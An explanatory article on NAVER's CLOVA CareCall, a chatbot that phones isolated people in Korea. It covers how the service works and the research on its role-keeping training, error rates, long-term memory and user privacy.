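# NAVER CLOVA CareCall: AI check-up calls to people living alone, and the research on their safety

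## What CareCall does and how a call is handled

CLOVA CareCall is a telephone service from the Korean internet company NAVER. A chatbot calls people who live alone one or more times a week and talks with them for two or three minutes about meals, sleep, health and daily life. Most of them are old, and some are middle-aged. Local government staff see the results and contact anyone who seems to be in trouble. NAVER started the service in Haeundae, a district of Busan, in November 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

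CareCall attracted researchers early because few chatbots of this kind were talking to vulnerable people on behalf of a public authority at the time. *Understanding the Benefits and Challenges of Deploying Conversational AI* (Jo, Epstein and colleagues, 2023) describes how the system works, drawing on interviews with the developers. Two of the four authors worked for NAVER and Jo was an intern there, so their description is well informed but not independent.

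### Why local governments wanted it

In a solitary death, someone who has lived cut off from other people dies alone, sometimes with nobody noticing for days or weeks. Korea has a law on such deaths, the Act on the Prevention and Management of Lonely Death, and Jo and colleagues give it as the motive for CareCall.

People aged 60 and over made up 47.5% of Korea's solitary deaths in 2021, according to a Yonsei University study that NAVER (2026) published, so more than half were among younger people. In Seoul, middle-aged people accounted for the largest share of solitary deaths of any age group, which is why the city's pilot called people in their 40s to 60s.

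Welfare officers already phone isolated people to ask how they are, but there are too few officers to phone everyone often. In April 2022 NAVER said Haeundae had taken up the service because it lacked staff. Estimates of how much labour CareCall saves differ widely. In the Cabinet Secretariat's *AIを活用した高齢者の見守り電話サービス*, an entry for a Japanese government innovation contest, NAVER's Japanese subsidiary claimed that calling 10,000 people took 100 staff before CareCall and 5 afterwards. The Yonsei researchers surveyed institutions using the service and found a much smaller saving. Across all the institutions that answered, they valued the staff time saved on phone calls at about 15.5 million won, or some 870 hours at their rate of 17,842 won an hour. In Seoul, officials kept making their own calls alongside the chatbot's, partly because the pilot was short. So far, CareCall seems to do more to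 increase how often people are called than to free up officers' time.

### From a fixed script to a language model

From March 2020 to March 2022, NAVER's earlier CareCall system automatically phoned people under COVID-19 monitoring twice a day to ask about fever and coughs. It made 1.3 million calls for 18 local governments.

The COVID-19 version uses task-oriented dialogue, in which the system has a defined goal and follows set steps until it has collected the facts it needs. A chatbot that books flights works the same way, collecting the destination, date and airline. Open-domain dialogue is free conversation on any topic. If a user mentions that she eats kimchi, an open-domain chatbot can ask whether she makes it herself, even though nobody scripted that question. NAVER said in a December 2022 report on its AI ethics, written with Seoul National University, that older people in Haeundae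 had been reluctant to hold repetitive, one-sided conversations with a rule-based system and found the open-domain version friendlier.

Large language models made free conversation of this quality practical. A language model is a program that estimates which token, meaning a word or piece of a word, is likely to come next in a text. It writes by repeatedly choosing a likely token and adding it to the text. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that store its knowledge, until its predictions fit a vast collection of human writing. A model is considered large when it has billions of parameters.

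Engineers measure how surprising a text is to a model by its perplexity. If the model gives the successive tokens of a text the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gives every token in a text a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10 on that text. If each probability is one in two, the perplexity is 2. A lower perplexity means the model assigns the text a higher probability.

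Developers commonly fit a general model to a particular job in two ways. In fine-tuning, they continue training the model on examples of the job, which changes its parameters. In-context learning leaves the parameters unchanged. Developers put instructions or examples into the model's input, and the model continues the pattern. Jo and colleagues give the example of a list that pairs apple with fruit and onion with vegetable, then stops after milk. A large model will probably supply "dairy", although nobody trained it to sort food.

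CareCall's developers used both methods on HyperCLOVA, NAVER's Korean language model. Jo and colleagues report that it has 82 billion parameters and was trained on 561.8 billion tokens from Korean blogs, forums, news articles, comments and question-and-answer sites. NAVER also announced a version with 205 billion parameters in May 2021, according to its own account in Futurium's *AI for people*. Developers cannot fully predict what such a model will say. For example, it might offer to ring the user's daughter, which CareCall cannot do. A written role specification rules out such promises, and NAVER trained the chatbot to follow it.

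### One call from start to finish

Before the first call, an official tells the user that the caller will be an AI, and the user consents to the service. NAVER asks for separate consent to process health information. Staff then schedule the person for one to three calls a week.

When the user picks up, the system verifies who is speaking and confirms consent. The chatbot opens with something ordinary, such as whether the user slept well. It does not announce at every call that it is an AI. NAVER decided that constant reminders would spoil the comfort people take in the conversation, and relied instead on the explanation at enrolment and on the chatbot's replies when the matter comes up. Asked its age or sex, for instance, it answers that it is an AI and has neither. (The voice, Jo and colleagues note, is female.)

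Speech recognition software turns the user's answer into text. NAVER's engine, NEST, learns the sounds of speech and the patterns of the language together. NAVER built it to handle dialect, unclear pronunciation and ungrammatical sentences, all of which matter in phone calls with elderly people. Transcription errors can affect the chatbot's reply, because the chatbot composes it from the transcript alone.

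Published accounts differ on how the system then produces its reply. According to Jo and colleagues, at every turn it picks 20 relevant conversations from a large collection of examples, adds them to HyperCLOVA's input along with the conversation so far, and has the model write the next line, a method called in-context learning. According to NAVER's 2022 report, the system searches about 150,000 ready-made replies, shortlists 20 and chooses the most suitable, and the model writes a new one only if none is suitable. The difference matters for safety because developers can inspect ready-made replies in advance but can only steer a model that writes each line afresh. NAVER may have used both designs at different times or in different versions.

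Speech synthesis then turns the text into a voice. NAVER trained the voice on recordings of customer service staff and adjusted its speed and intonation for older listeners. The company aimed for a reply within about a second of the user's last word. This exchange repeats for two or three minutes, and then the call ends.

After the call, the conversation is processed by classifiers, which are models that sort text into fixed categories. They mark each of five health items (meals, sleep, general health, going out and exercise) as positive, negative or unknown. A user who complained of lying awake should get a negative mark for sleep, and exercise should stay unknown if it never came up. Some items may well not come up in a free conversation of two or three minutes, and an unknown mark doesn't mean the user is doing well on that item. The classifiers also raise an emergency alert for signs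 such as dizziness, chest pain, high fever or difficulty breathing.

The marks and alerts appear on a dashboard, a web page where staff can review the people in their charge and play back recordings. The dashboard also lists unanswered calls, which may be its most important entries for preventing solitary deaths. Kang reported in *Naver Officially Launches 'Clova Care Call'... AI Checks on the Well-being* that, at the official launch in May 2022, the system put a special mark on people who had not answered for two consecutive weeks. By the end of that year, NAVER described the trigger as two consecutive unanswered calls. With one call a week, someone who dies the day after answering would not be marked until thirteen days after their death. With two calls a week, the mark would appear within a week. Officials can also see a single missed call, so they need not wait for the mark.

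Everything after that depends on a person. In most places that have used CareCall, this is a welfare officer or a part-time worker hired for the job, whom researchers call a teleoperator. Seoul hired 14 part-time teleoperators through a social enterprise that employs retired people over 55. They were told to check the recordings for negative signs, such as skipped meals or poor sleep, and to look at any emergency alerts. If they found a problem, they told their team and phoned the user. If that call revealed something worth pursuing, they wrote a report for the officials who provide social care in the user's district. Where a welfare officer does the monitoring, the case passes through fewer people, because the officer can often arrange help directly.

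The Asia Business Daily's *Naver's 'AI Check-in Calls' for Elderly Living Alone Adopted by Over Half* reports a case from the city of Suncheon in which a welfare officer noticed signs of ill health in what a user had said during a call, went to the person's home and found a patient with cirrhosis who needed emergency care. The story comes from a NAVER announcement and doesn't show how often such follow-up fails. In a 2025 press release, NAVER wrote that the service "immediately connects the caller" to welfare agencies or medical institutions, but in the procedure that Jo and colleagues observed, the alerts came after the call and a person had to act on them.

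### Growth, and where the service stands in late 2026

NAVER announced the Haeundae pilot on 29 November 2021. Kang's *Naver Launches 'Clova Care Call' AI to Check Emotional Well-being of Elderly* described CareCall as the first Korean AI call service to use a model of this size. Daegu, Incheon and Seoul followed from February 2022. Twenty local governments were trying the service by its official launch on 30 May, and NAVER counted 38 by October.

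Provinces joined as well as cities. North Jeolla signed an agreement in June 2023 for CareCall to phone 500 people at risk, according to Smart City Korea's *전북도 네이버와 손잡고 고독사 예방 선제 대응 나서* (2023). In September 2024, NAVER announced that 128 of the country's 229 cities, counties and districts had adopted CareCall. The service had 30,000 users in August 2024, twice as many as a year earlier.

Those two figures work out to an average of about 230 users per municipality. Adoption by more than half of Korea's municipalities therefore does not mean that the service reaches close to half of the Koreans who live alone.

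The 30,000 figure is also the latest user count available, and it is more than two years old. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Cloud Introduces Innovative AI Services for Public Administration, Including Naver Works* (2025) put the number of customers at more than 150 local governments in December 2025. The number of users has probably grown too, but by an unknown amount.

CareCall first expanded abroad in Japan, where NAVER Cloud, the subsidiary that sells it, began a trial in the city of Izumo in December 2024 and signed an agreement with the city in June 2025. Nearly 30% of Izumo's residents are 65 or older, and the city is short of care staff. NAVER described the agreement as Japan's first use of AI for check-in calls that social workers used to make. The plan was to cover the whole city by the first half of 2026. In May 2026, NAVER Cloud and Izumo presented their results to officials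 from other Japanese local governments at a trade fair in Tokyo. The service was called Naver Care Call there, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Cloud Showcases 'Naver Care Call' at Japan's Largest Public Sector Exhibition* (2026).

On 3 November 2026, the Korean news site Newsway reported that NAVER Cloud had given CareCall its own terms of service and was splitting it off as a separate line of business (유, 2026, *네이버, 의료 AI 이어 시니어 케어까지···헬스케어 사업판 키운다*). NAVER wants to expand it beyond local governments into private health care, with partnerships in dementia prevention and in care based on body-composition data. The reporter sees this as part of a strategy to connect NAVER's medical AI, electronic medical records and health data businesses. Local governments have so far supplied or hired the staff who read the dashboard and make home visits, and a private customer would have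 to find someone else to do this follow-up.

NAVER Cloud's current user guide says that CareCall conversations now run on HyperCLOVA X, the successor to HyperCLOVA that NAVER announced in August 2023, although the company's Korean product page still names the original model. The guide also describes a feature that adds a set task to the free conversation. When the authorities issue a severe weather warning, the chatbot tells the user what precautions to take, and after the weather has passed it asks about damage. This brings back some of the task-oriented dialogue that CareCall used during COVID-19. The 2022 engineering papers tested chatbots built on the original HyperCLOVA, so their error rates do not necessarily apply to the current system.

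## Keeping the chatbot within its role

HyperCLOVA learned from text written by many people, so it can continue a conversation in the voice of a doctor, a shopkeeper or somebody's daughter, but a telephone service needs the same caller every time. CLOVA (2022), NAVER's AI division, explained in an engineering post that training on conversations from many sources makes a chatbot fluent but gives it no fixed identity. Training on conversations of a single kind would fix the identity, but these are expensive to collect, and none existed for a role as new as CareCall's.

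NAVER's researchers got around this by having HyperCLOVA write most of the training conversations. *Building a Role Specified Open-Domain Dialogue System Leveraging Large-Scale Language Models* (Bae, Kwak and colleagues, 2022) describes the method and compares several chatbots built with it. According to CLOVA, NAVER developed and launched CareCall through this process. That makes the paper the most detailed public account of how the company tried to stop the chatbot from saying the wrong thing, although the company was testing its own product.

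### The role specification

The role specification describes a polite, respectful AI that phones older people living alone, asks how they are and chats about everyday life. It also lists things the chatbot must not say. The chatbot must not offer to visit the user, play a song or phone the user's daughter, because CareCall can do none of these. A false offer can do harm, because a user who believes the chatbot is phoning her daughter might not make the call herself.

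The chatbot was also not allowed to bring up the day's weather, because its input included no weather information and any remark would have been a guess. The rule changed in January 2023, when NAVER added the severe weather warnings based on local governments' emergency alerts.

Any chatbot turn that breaks the specification is an out-of-bounds utterance. Bae and colleagues also count turns that make no sense in context. Offering to play music therefore counts as one error, and so does cheerfully asking about lunch just after the user has described a fall, although the two differ greatly in how much harm they can do.

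### Turning 250 conversations into 25,000

The researchers started with 250 dialogues written by people. They put examples into the input of a version of HyperCLOVA with 39 billion parameters, which then wrote 25,000 new dialogues in the same manner, playing both the chatbot and the older person. The prompt that CLOVA published is short. It states that an AI agent is checking on senior citizens, that the AI leads the conversation, and that the two talk for four or five turns about topics such as health and hobbies. (For the service itself, NAVER gives rounder and slightly higher figures of about 300 written dialogues and 30,000 generated ones.)

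A prompt of a few lines cannot convey every rule in the specification, and many of the generated dialogues broke one. Human annotators read each dialogue and marked the first chatbot turn that broke a rule. The turns before it became positive examples, which show the chatbot what to say, and the marked turn became a negative example. The researchers discarded everything after it because turns that follow a mistake are poor examples of how a conversation should continue. They kept only 30.4% of the generated utterances.

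Checking a dialogue took 88 seconds on average, while writing one from scratch took 1,170, so NAVER claims the method is 13 times faster. That somewhat overstates the saving, because the annotators discarded most of what they read. If written and generated dialogues are about the same length, the method is closer to four times faster per usable line.

Generated dialogues also suit a health service because they expose nobody's private conversations. But a language model invents the older people in them, and the workers who correct the dialogues may not notice what the model leaves out because, as Jo and colleagues point out, they are unlikely to belong to the population the chatbot will call. NAVER said it prioritized human-written dialogues on health topics to reduce the risk of wrong information or bad advice.

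In the next stage, testers chatted with a chatbot trained on the filtered data and pressed a "Fix" button whenever it said something outside its role. HyperCLOVA then proposed another reply. The tester kept pressing until an acceptable reply appeared, then continued the conversation. Each correction gave the researchers a bad reply and a good reply to the same remark. These pairs are particularly useful for training because the bad replies are mistakes the chatbot actually made.

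The button also provided the data for the error rate, which is the share of the chatbot's turns that testers had to correct.

### Choosing a reply or writing one

With this data in hand, Bae and colleagues compared several ways of producing a reply.

The simplest method adds a filter to a model that writes freely. HyperCLOVA drafts a reply by in-context learning, and a classifier trained on the positive and negative examples checks whether the draft falls outside the chatbot's role. The system then needs a replacement for any rejected draft. The classifier must also recognise kinds of mistake that may not appear in its training data.

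In response selection, the chatbot picks each reply from a store of lines that annotators have already approved, instead of generating one. It therefore cannot offer to visit unless an annotator let such a line through. But an approved line can still be wrong for the moment, such as "That's wonderful news" said to someone whose friend has died. To catch such mismatches, the researchers had HyperCLOVA calculate the chosen line's perplexity, a measure of how surprising it is as a continuation of the conversation. The system rejects the line if its perplexity is above a set threshold.

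For response generation, by contrast, the researchers fine-tuned HyperCLOVA on the positive examples and had it write every reply from scratch. The model can respond to anything the user brings up, but nobody has read its replies in advance.

The last design combines the two. The system first looks for an approved line, and if the perplexity check rejects that line, the fine-tuned model writes a new one. Most of the conversation can then stay close to text that people have checked, while the model covers topics that have no prepared line.

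### Training on what not to say

Ordinary fine-tuning only shows a model good replies. It raises their probability and does nothing directly about bad ones, which the model may still consider likely because people say such things all the time in its original training text. The researchers therefore added unlikelihood training, which uses the negative examples to push bad replies down. Training adjusts the model to make the following quantity, called the loss, as small as possible:

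L = L_MLE(positive) + α · L_UL(negative)

MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimation, the standard way of training a language model. For a positive example, the first term is the sum of −log p over the tokens of the reply, where p is the probability the model assigns to each token given its context. The sum is small when the model assigns the reply a high probability.

UL stands for unlikelihood. For a negative example, the second term sums −log(1 − p) over the tokens of the bad reply, where p is the model's probability for each token. The term is small when these probabilities are low. The weight α sets how much the negative examples count. If α is zero, only ordinary fine-tuning is left.

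Suppose the model gives a token a probability of 0.9. That token adds about 0.11 to the loss in a good reply and about 2.30 in a bad one. Training on the bad reply changes the parameters to lower that probability. At a probability of 0.1, the two figures are reversed.

One difficulty is that bad replies consist mostly of harmless words. "I'll call your daughter" contains nothing that the chatbot should avoid in general, so a very large α could teach it to avoid ordinary language. Each negative example includes the conversation that led up to it, so the model can learn that the reply is wrong in that context. Even if the training goes well, bad replies are still possible, only less likely. Approved lines give a firmer guarantee about wording, but they may still not fit the conversation.

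### How often the chatbots went wrong

The table gives the error rates that Bae and colleagues measured. The last column is an illustrative calculation of the chance that a call with ten chatbot turns contains at least one error, if errors occur independently in each turn.

| Chatbot | Error rate per turn | Chance of an error in ten turns |
|---|---|---|
| In-context learning alone | 35.83% | 99% |
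| Fine-tuned on positive examples | 4.72% | 38% |
| With unlikelihood training added | 3.82% | 32% |
| Selection, with generation as fallback | 2.56% | 23% |
| The same, after training on feedback from live chats | 2.00% | 18% |

Fine-tuning on the filtered dialogues brought by far the largest improvement. With in-context learning alone, 35.83% of the chatbot's turns needed correcting, too many for public use. HyperCLOVA had not gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, a later training stage that uses people's ratings to teach a model to follow instructions. A current model might keep to its role far better with a prompt alone, so this result is weak evidence of how well prompting works today.

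The smaller improvements are less certain. If each test covered about 1,600 chatbot turns, chance could explain the drops from 4.72% to 3.82% and from 2.56% to 2.00%, but not the overall drop from 4.72% to 2.00%. Response selection alone did slightly worse than generation, according to CLOVA. The chatbot was restricted to approved lines and ran out of suitable ones.

A chatbot could keep its error rate low by answering "I see" to everything. The researchers checked for this with a measure called the sensibleness and specificity average, in which judges decide whether each reply makes sense and whether it is specific to the conversation. "I see" makes sense but would fit almost any conversation. The chatbot scored 85.75, compared with 89.22 for humans. CLOVA reports that the chatbot came close to humans on sensibleness and fell further behind on specificity, so it was a little duller than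 a person but not evasive.

### What 2% means over thousands of calls

At an error rate of 2% per turn, the chance of ten turns without an error is 0.98^10, or about 82%, which leaves an 18% chance of at least one error. CareCall ends a call after at most 15 exchanges, and in a call of that length the chance rises to 26%.

CareCall had around 6,000 users in October 2022 and called them weekly, according to Jo, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Long-Term Memory on Self-Disclosure*. If each call had ten chatbot turns, that would be 60,000 turns a week. An error rate of 2% would produce about 1,200 errors, spread over some 1,100 calls. This is only a rough guide to scale, because calls vary in length, some users don't pick up, and the rate on the phone may differ from the rate in the test. Most of the errors would probably be awkward rather than dangerous, but no welfare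 office could review 1,200 of them a week by hand, even if it knew which calls contained them. The dashboard alerts staff to signs of trouble in what the user says, but none of the published descriptions mentions an alert for what the chatbot says.

Dangerous errors are rarer and harder to measure. Bae and colleagues found no unsafe turns in a test of 1,599 chatbot turns. That is reassuring, but the true rate may not be zero. If one turn in a thousand were unsafe, a test of this size would still have about a one in five chance of finding none. At the usual 95% level of confidence, the true rate could be as high as about 0.19%, which would mean more than 100 unsafe turns a week at 60,000 turns a week. The real number may be far lower, but the test was too small to show that.

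A more serious limitation is that the testers behaved as ordinary users and did not try to provoke the chatbot. This gives a reasonable estimate of how a typical call will go but finds few of the failures that appear under pressure, so safety testers usually also attack a system on purpose. CareCall's users have little reason to attack it, but some are depressed, confused, drunk or in pain when CareCall calls, and a tester having a pleasant chat won't produce those conversations. The testers also worked at a screen, so the error rate they found probably leaves out mistakes caused by speech recognition mishearing the user.

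### The mistakes that developers remembered

Ten of CareCall's developers later described the chatbot's errors to Jo and colleagues. Their examples, recalled from memory, show what the errors sounded like. The developers gave no frequencies, so their accounts cannot confirm or correct the 2% figure.

Early in development, the chatbot kept proposing outings. If a user had no plans for the weekend, it might ask "How about going to a karaoke with me?" or suggest a hike. One designer called this the hardest part of the work, because the example dialogues contained no such invitations. Leaving them out did not prevent them, because HyperCLOVA had learned from text in which people with a free weekend invite each other out. The developers also had to teach the chatbot to turn down invitations from users, such as one to play billiards.

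Another developer recalled that the chatbot said "Congratulations!" to a person who felt unwell. He didn't know why, but guessed that the system had misread something. The word is harmless and would pass any check of approved lines, so this looks like the kind of reply the perplexity threshold is meant to catch, one that doesn't fit the conversation, though the developer did not say which part of the system produced it.

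The worst example came from a designer who said the chatbot had "recently" told someone, "Hope you stay healthy not to burden your family." The interviews took place around the summer of 2022, after the official launch, but she did not say whether the remark came up in a test or in a real call. Many isolated people already fear being a burden, and hearing this from a service that the local government sent to look after them could do real damage. A list of forbidden offers does not catch the remark, which doesn't promise anything CareCall can't do or claim that the chatbot has a human body. It would probably even score well on sensibleness and specificity. Somebody has to recognise such a remark as cruel and mark it as a negative example, usually after the chatbot has said it.

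Repairs are slow for the same reason. The designer said that with a scripted chatbot, the team would edit the script. With a language model, they have to work out what pattern in the conversation led to the reply, change the training data, and then check whether the problem is gone. NAVER says it retrains the model promptly when it finds a problematic utterance, but the developers told the interviewers that they did not have full control of the system.

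### Which version answered the phone

The error rates would be more useful if it were clear which of the tested designs went into service, and the published accounts disagree.

NAVER's account of the reply system matches the combined design in the paper, which uses stored replies first and the model as a fallback. In Jo and colleagues' account, the model instead writes every line from examples in its input. They add that NAVER also fine-tuned it to make undesirable phrases less likely. The 2024 study by Jo, Jeong and colleagues, which drew on internal design documents, gives the model's size as 6.9 billion parameters instead of 82 billion. It says the model was steered by fine-tuning on example dialogues and doesn't mention examples in the input. The smaller model was cheaper and answered faster, which matters on the phone.

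The 2024 account and NAVER's report fit together fairly well. A fine-tuned model of 6.9 billion parameters could have served as the fallback when no stored reply was suitable, as in the best design in the paper. The 2023 description differs from both. In it, the system fetches 20 examples at each turn, while in NAVER's report it fetches 20 candidate replies. Because the number is the same, the examples may be a misunderstanding of the candidate replies, unless the design changed in between.

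If the combined design was in use, 2.00% is the best available estimate for CareCall in 2022. If the chatbot relied mainly on examples in its input, none of the paper's figures applies directly, because the 35.83% comes from in-context learning without any fine-tuning. None of these accounts reports an error rate from real calls, though NAVER could calculate one from its recordings.

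## Remembering the user from one call to the next

When NAVER launched CareCall, the chatbot kept no information from one call to the next. It asked the same general questions every week, and users who had already told it about an operation or a bad leg complained. Storing what users say would address this, but stored facts go out of date. The chatbot can still seem inattentive if it asks about a sore throat that cleared up two weeks ago.

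*Keep Me Updated! Memory Management in Long-term Conversations* (Bae, Kwak and colleagues) describes how NAVER's researchers tried to keep the chatbot's long-term memory current. This memory is the information about a user that the system stores after one call and uses in later ones. The paper appeared in December 2022 in the Findings of EMNLP, a conference on language processing. NAVER had already added memory to the live service that September.

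### How the memory is updated

After a call, a version of HyperCLOVA with 6.9 billion parameters reads the transcript and writes a few short sentences about the user, such as "Has a dog". It was trained on summaries that people had written or corrected. These summaries left out passing details, such as eating three eggs for breakfast, because they would be of little use in a later call.

A classifier then compares every sentence already in memory with every new one and chooses one of four operations for each pair. The examples come from the paper.

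| Operation | What stays | When it applies | Old sentence | New sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASS | The old sentence | It already contains the new information | Goes hiking every weekend | Goes hiking |
| REPLACE | The new sentence | It contradicts the old one or adds to it | Living alone | Being with daughter for a while |
| APPEND | Both | They concern different things | Eating properly | Receiving physiotherapy |
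| DELETE | Neither | The matter is over | Had sore throat | Throat is fully recovered |

DELETE discards "Throat is fully recovered" even though it is true, because Bae and colleagues feared that any mention of an illness in the input could lead the model to talk as if the user were still ill.

Each old sentence meets several new ones, so the operations can conflict. The algorithm settles this by working in a fixed order:

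1. Classify every pair of old and new sentences.
2. Remove every old sentence that received REPLACE or DELETE in any pair.
3. Remove every new sentence that received DELETE in any pair.
4. Compare the new sentences with the old ones that survived step 2, and remove any new sentence that received PASS.
5. Store the remaining old and new sentences together as the memory for the next call.

The restriction in step 4 stops the system from discarding a new sentence as a duplicate of an old one that is itself being removed. Suppose the memory holds "Has back pain and takes painkillers", and the new sentences are "Back hurts" and "Stopped taking painkillers". The first new sentence gets PASS because the old one already covers it. The second gets REPLACE, which removes the old sentence. Discarding "Back hurts" as well would leave no record of the back pain, so the system keeps it.

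For a full example, take a user with three stored sentences, whose latest call produced two new ones:

| Old memory | New: "The cold is better" | New: "Went to the hospital" |
|---|---|---|
| Has a cold and takes medicine | DELETE | APPEND |
| Plans to see a doctor | APPEND | REPLACE |
| Likes paper crafts | APPEND | APPEND |

The cold and the news of recovery both disappear. The APPEND in the first row does not keep the old sentence, because a single DELETE removes it. The hospital visit replaces the plan to see a doctor. No pair received PASS, so the new memory is "Likes paper crafts" and "Went to the hospital".

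The chatbot can then ask how the hospital visit went, but its memory no longer includes the cold that prompted it. Bae and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a user has gastroenteritis and a doctor has banned alcohol, meat and flour. If the system deletes the record of the illness, it keeps the diet without the reason for it. The researchers suggest that a graph linking related memories might help.

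Each comparison takes about 80 milliseconds on one graphics processor, so the six in this example take about half a second. They run after the user has hung up. With the average numbers of old and new sentences in the researchers' data, a call needs about ten comparisons. For 6,000 weekly users, that is about 80 minutes of one processor's time per week. But each old sentence is compared with each new one, so a user with 100 stored sentences and three new ones would need 300 comparisons, which would take 24 seconds.

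Choi, On and colleagues (2023), in *Effortless Integration of Memory Management into Open-Domain Conversation Systems*, avoided this multiplication. Their model reads the whole memory alongside one new sentence and makes a single decision to add the sentence, ignore it, or use it to replace a particular old one. In their tests on English conversations, the number of stored entries per 100 turns fell from about 118 to 70. However, their method has no DELETE operation, so an entry about a throat problem would stay in memory after the user recovered.

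During the next call, a retrieval model picks the five stored sentences most relevant to the conversation so far. It measures relevance by converting the conversation and each sentence into lists of numbers and calculating how similar the lists are. The system adds the five sentences to HyperCLOVA's input. HyperCLOVA may then ask about the hospital visit, but the system doesn't require it to.

### How well it worked in tests

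Bae and colleagues tested the classifier on 300 pairs of sentences. Three people had labelled each pair, and the majority label was treated as correct. The classifier was right 84.1% of the time. The researchers estimated human accuracy at 87.5%, the rate at which individual annotators matched the majority label. That estimate is slightly high, since each annotator's own vote helped form the majority.

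A model trained only to recognise logical relations, such as contradiction, scored 71.5%. Remembering a user takes common sense as well as logic. For example, planning to see a doctor doesn't contradict having been to the hospital, but most people would assume that the visit fulfilled the plan.

DELETE was the correct operation for only about 5% of the labelled pairs, or roughly 15 in a test of this size. The overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how reliably the system uses DELETE, the only operation that discards both sentences. A wrong DELETE could make the chatbot forget an illness that the user still has.

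To test the complete system, the researchers paid crowdworkers, people who do small tasks online, to chat with it for five sessions in a row. Each of the 155 series used one of three chatbots: one without memory, one that accumulated memories without updating them, and one that updated them. After every session, the worker rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with statements such as "This chatbot remembered what I said before." The researchers standardised each worker's ratings, so that 0 is that worker's average and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

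| Chatbot | Memorability, standardised | Memorability, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Without memory | −1.306 | 36 |
| Accumulating memories | 0.003 | 50 |
| Updating memories | 0.435 | 57 |

The chatbot that updated its memory scored higher than the one that only accumulated it, and the difference was statistically significant. Having any memory at all mattered more, adding 14 points, while keeping it current added about 6 more. Updating helped most in the fourth and fifth sessions, as one would expect if outdated facts pile up, but the accumulating chatbot scored slightly higher in the third.

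These workers typed their answers in the role of possible users and imagined that one or two weeks had passed between sessions. A worker who has just invented a cold will probably notice whether the chatbot brings it up, but an 80-year-old who mentioned a real one the week before may not. The tests were only in Korean, and no series of sessions was long enough to fill the chatbot's memory.

### What happened in real calls

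In 2024, Jo and colleagues reported what happened when CareCall began to remember real users. Three of the five authors worked for NAVER, and one of those three had also co-written the memory paper.

The live service remembers five topics: health, meals, sleep, places visited and pets. NAVER's developers chose them after studying which subjects pleased or annoyed users in 721 chatbot calls, and what human officers followed up in 102 calls. Officers also said that staying in all day was an important warning sign. The developers dropped family because they considered it too sensitive for people living alone. They also dropped hobbies after several users disliked the questions, including one who said they lived from hand to mouth and couldn't afford any.

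Jo and colleagues analysed 1,252 calls from the first ten weeks of service in four municipalities. Two had started with the memory version (66 users), and two had used the version without memory (81 users). They treated each chatbot turn and the user's reply as one unit and labelled it with any of 19 codes. In talk about health, for example, the codes separate a simple answer ("I'm not feeling well") from a detail ("I still have some pain in my legs").

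| Code | Per 100 calls, with memory | Per 100 calls, without memory |
|---|---|---|
| Details of a health problem | 59 | 27 |
| Details of treatment | 32 | 13 |
| Details about meals | 18 | 4 |
| Simple answers about sleep | 33 | 50 |
| Details of exercise or chores | 12 | 22 |
| Thanks to the chatbot | 88 | 50 |

Across all topics, users in the memory group gave 0.32 to 0.74 more details per call (95% confidence interval). Their calls lasted 88 seconds on average, compared with 75 seconds in the other group. Exercise may have come up less because calls were limited to 15 exchanges, so longer talk about health left less room for other topics. The count for sleep was lower partly because the researchers counted insomnia and sleeping pills under health and treatment.

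Some of the extra details could be useful to a welfare office. When the chatbot asked one woman about her knees in her tenth call, she said she needed a joint replacement but couldn't afford it. One man described the chatbot as an answering machine in his fourth call, but in his ninth he mentioned that he took psychiatric medication.

The count also rises because the chatbot's questions prompt disclosure. If it asks "Are you still seeing the doctor?", a plain "yes" counts as simple disclosure about treatment. The researchers also counted repeated information, because they considered an unchanged condition an update. More disclosure in this study therefore doesn't always mean that officials learned something new.

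### Whether memory caused the difference

These users were not randomly assigned to a version. The groups lived in different municipalities, and the calls without memory took place from March to May 2022, while those with memory took place from September to December 2022. Women made up 74% of the memory group and 60% of the group without memory. The researchers had no data on age or illness. If the municipalities that used the memory version enrolled sicker people, those people would have talked more about their health anyway.

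Jo and colleagues also excluded 27 users of the memory version, more than a quarter of those otherwise eligible, because the chatbot never referred to a memory in their first ten weeks. These users may well have had little to report. The researchers applied no such filter to the other group, so the exclusion probably exaggerates the difference between the groups, but it can't account for all of it. Even if each of the 27 had answered ten calls without describing any health problem in detail, the memory group would still have given about 40 such descriptions per 100 calls, compared with 27 in the other group.

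A comparison within the memory group avoids the differences between municipalities. In that group, each additional reference to a memory was associated with 7.7% more details per call. Users may open up more when the chatbot shows that it remembers them. But people who talk a lot about their illnesses also give it more to remember, so sharing more details may also lead to more references.

Memory probably led users to share more detail about their health, given the size of the gap and how directly the chatbot's questions invited it, but how much more is uncertain. NAVER could find out by randomly assigning new users in the same municipality to the version with memory or the one without.

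### Being remembered, and being asked again

Users of the memory version thanked the chatbot far more often, and interviews help explain why. Jo and colleagues interviewed nine users of the memory version, aged 61 to 81, in one municipality. An 81-year-old woman was touched that the chatbot asked about her toothache after a visit to the dentist, and said that even family can't remember everything. A 76-year-old man said he put off errands on Tuesdays so he wouldn't miss its call.

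The same man sometimes found the calls boring because the chatbot asked every week about his leg pain, which was his only complaint. The repetition bothered others more. The chatbot told an 86-year-old woman with a worn spine that she would be "feeling better in no time", and she replied that she was too old to get better. It kept asking about her back in later calls. It also asked a user who had lost most of her teeth how they were, as if the problem could improve.

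The update algorithm helps explain these questions. It removes a memory when the user reports a change. If the user says her back still hurts, the right operation is PASS, which keeps the old memory, so the chatbot can raise it again the following week. The algorithm tracks whether a fact is still true, but not how often the chatbot has asked about it or whether the condition can improve. Jo and colleagues suggest asking how a chronic illness affects daily life and what eases it, and letting welfare staff tell the system which conditions are permanent.

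### Privacy

Some users didn't want the chatbot to remember their health problems. A 61-year-old man thought it should pretend not to know that he had been ill, because the reminders annoyed him. A 65-year-old man was impressed when the chatbot asked how his clinic visit had gone, but he didn't want it to know which medicine he took. He avoided such questions by saying that he was "doing alright". This is a serious problem for a service meant to notice when people are unwell. Two men out of nine are too few to show how common the reaction is, and people with stronger objections may have refused the service or the interview.

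Everyone had consented to CareCall collecting health information. Jo and colleagues think the questions based on earlier calls made that collection more obvious. Bae and colleagues wrote that stored memories remain "absolutely private to the individual's conversation". But officials can play back CareCall recordings, so they can hear any memories the chatbot mentions.

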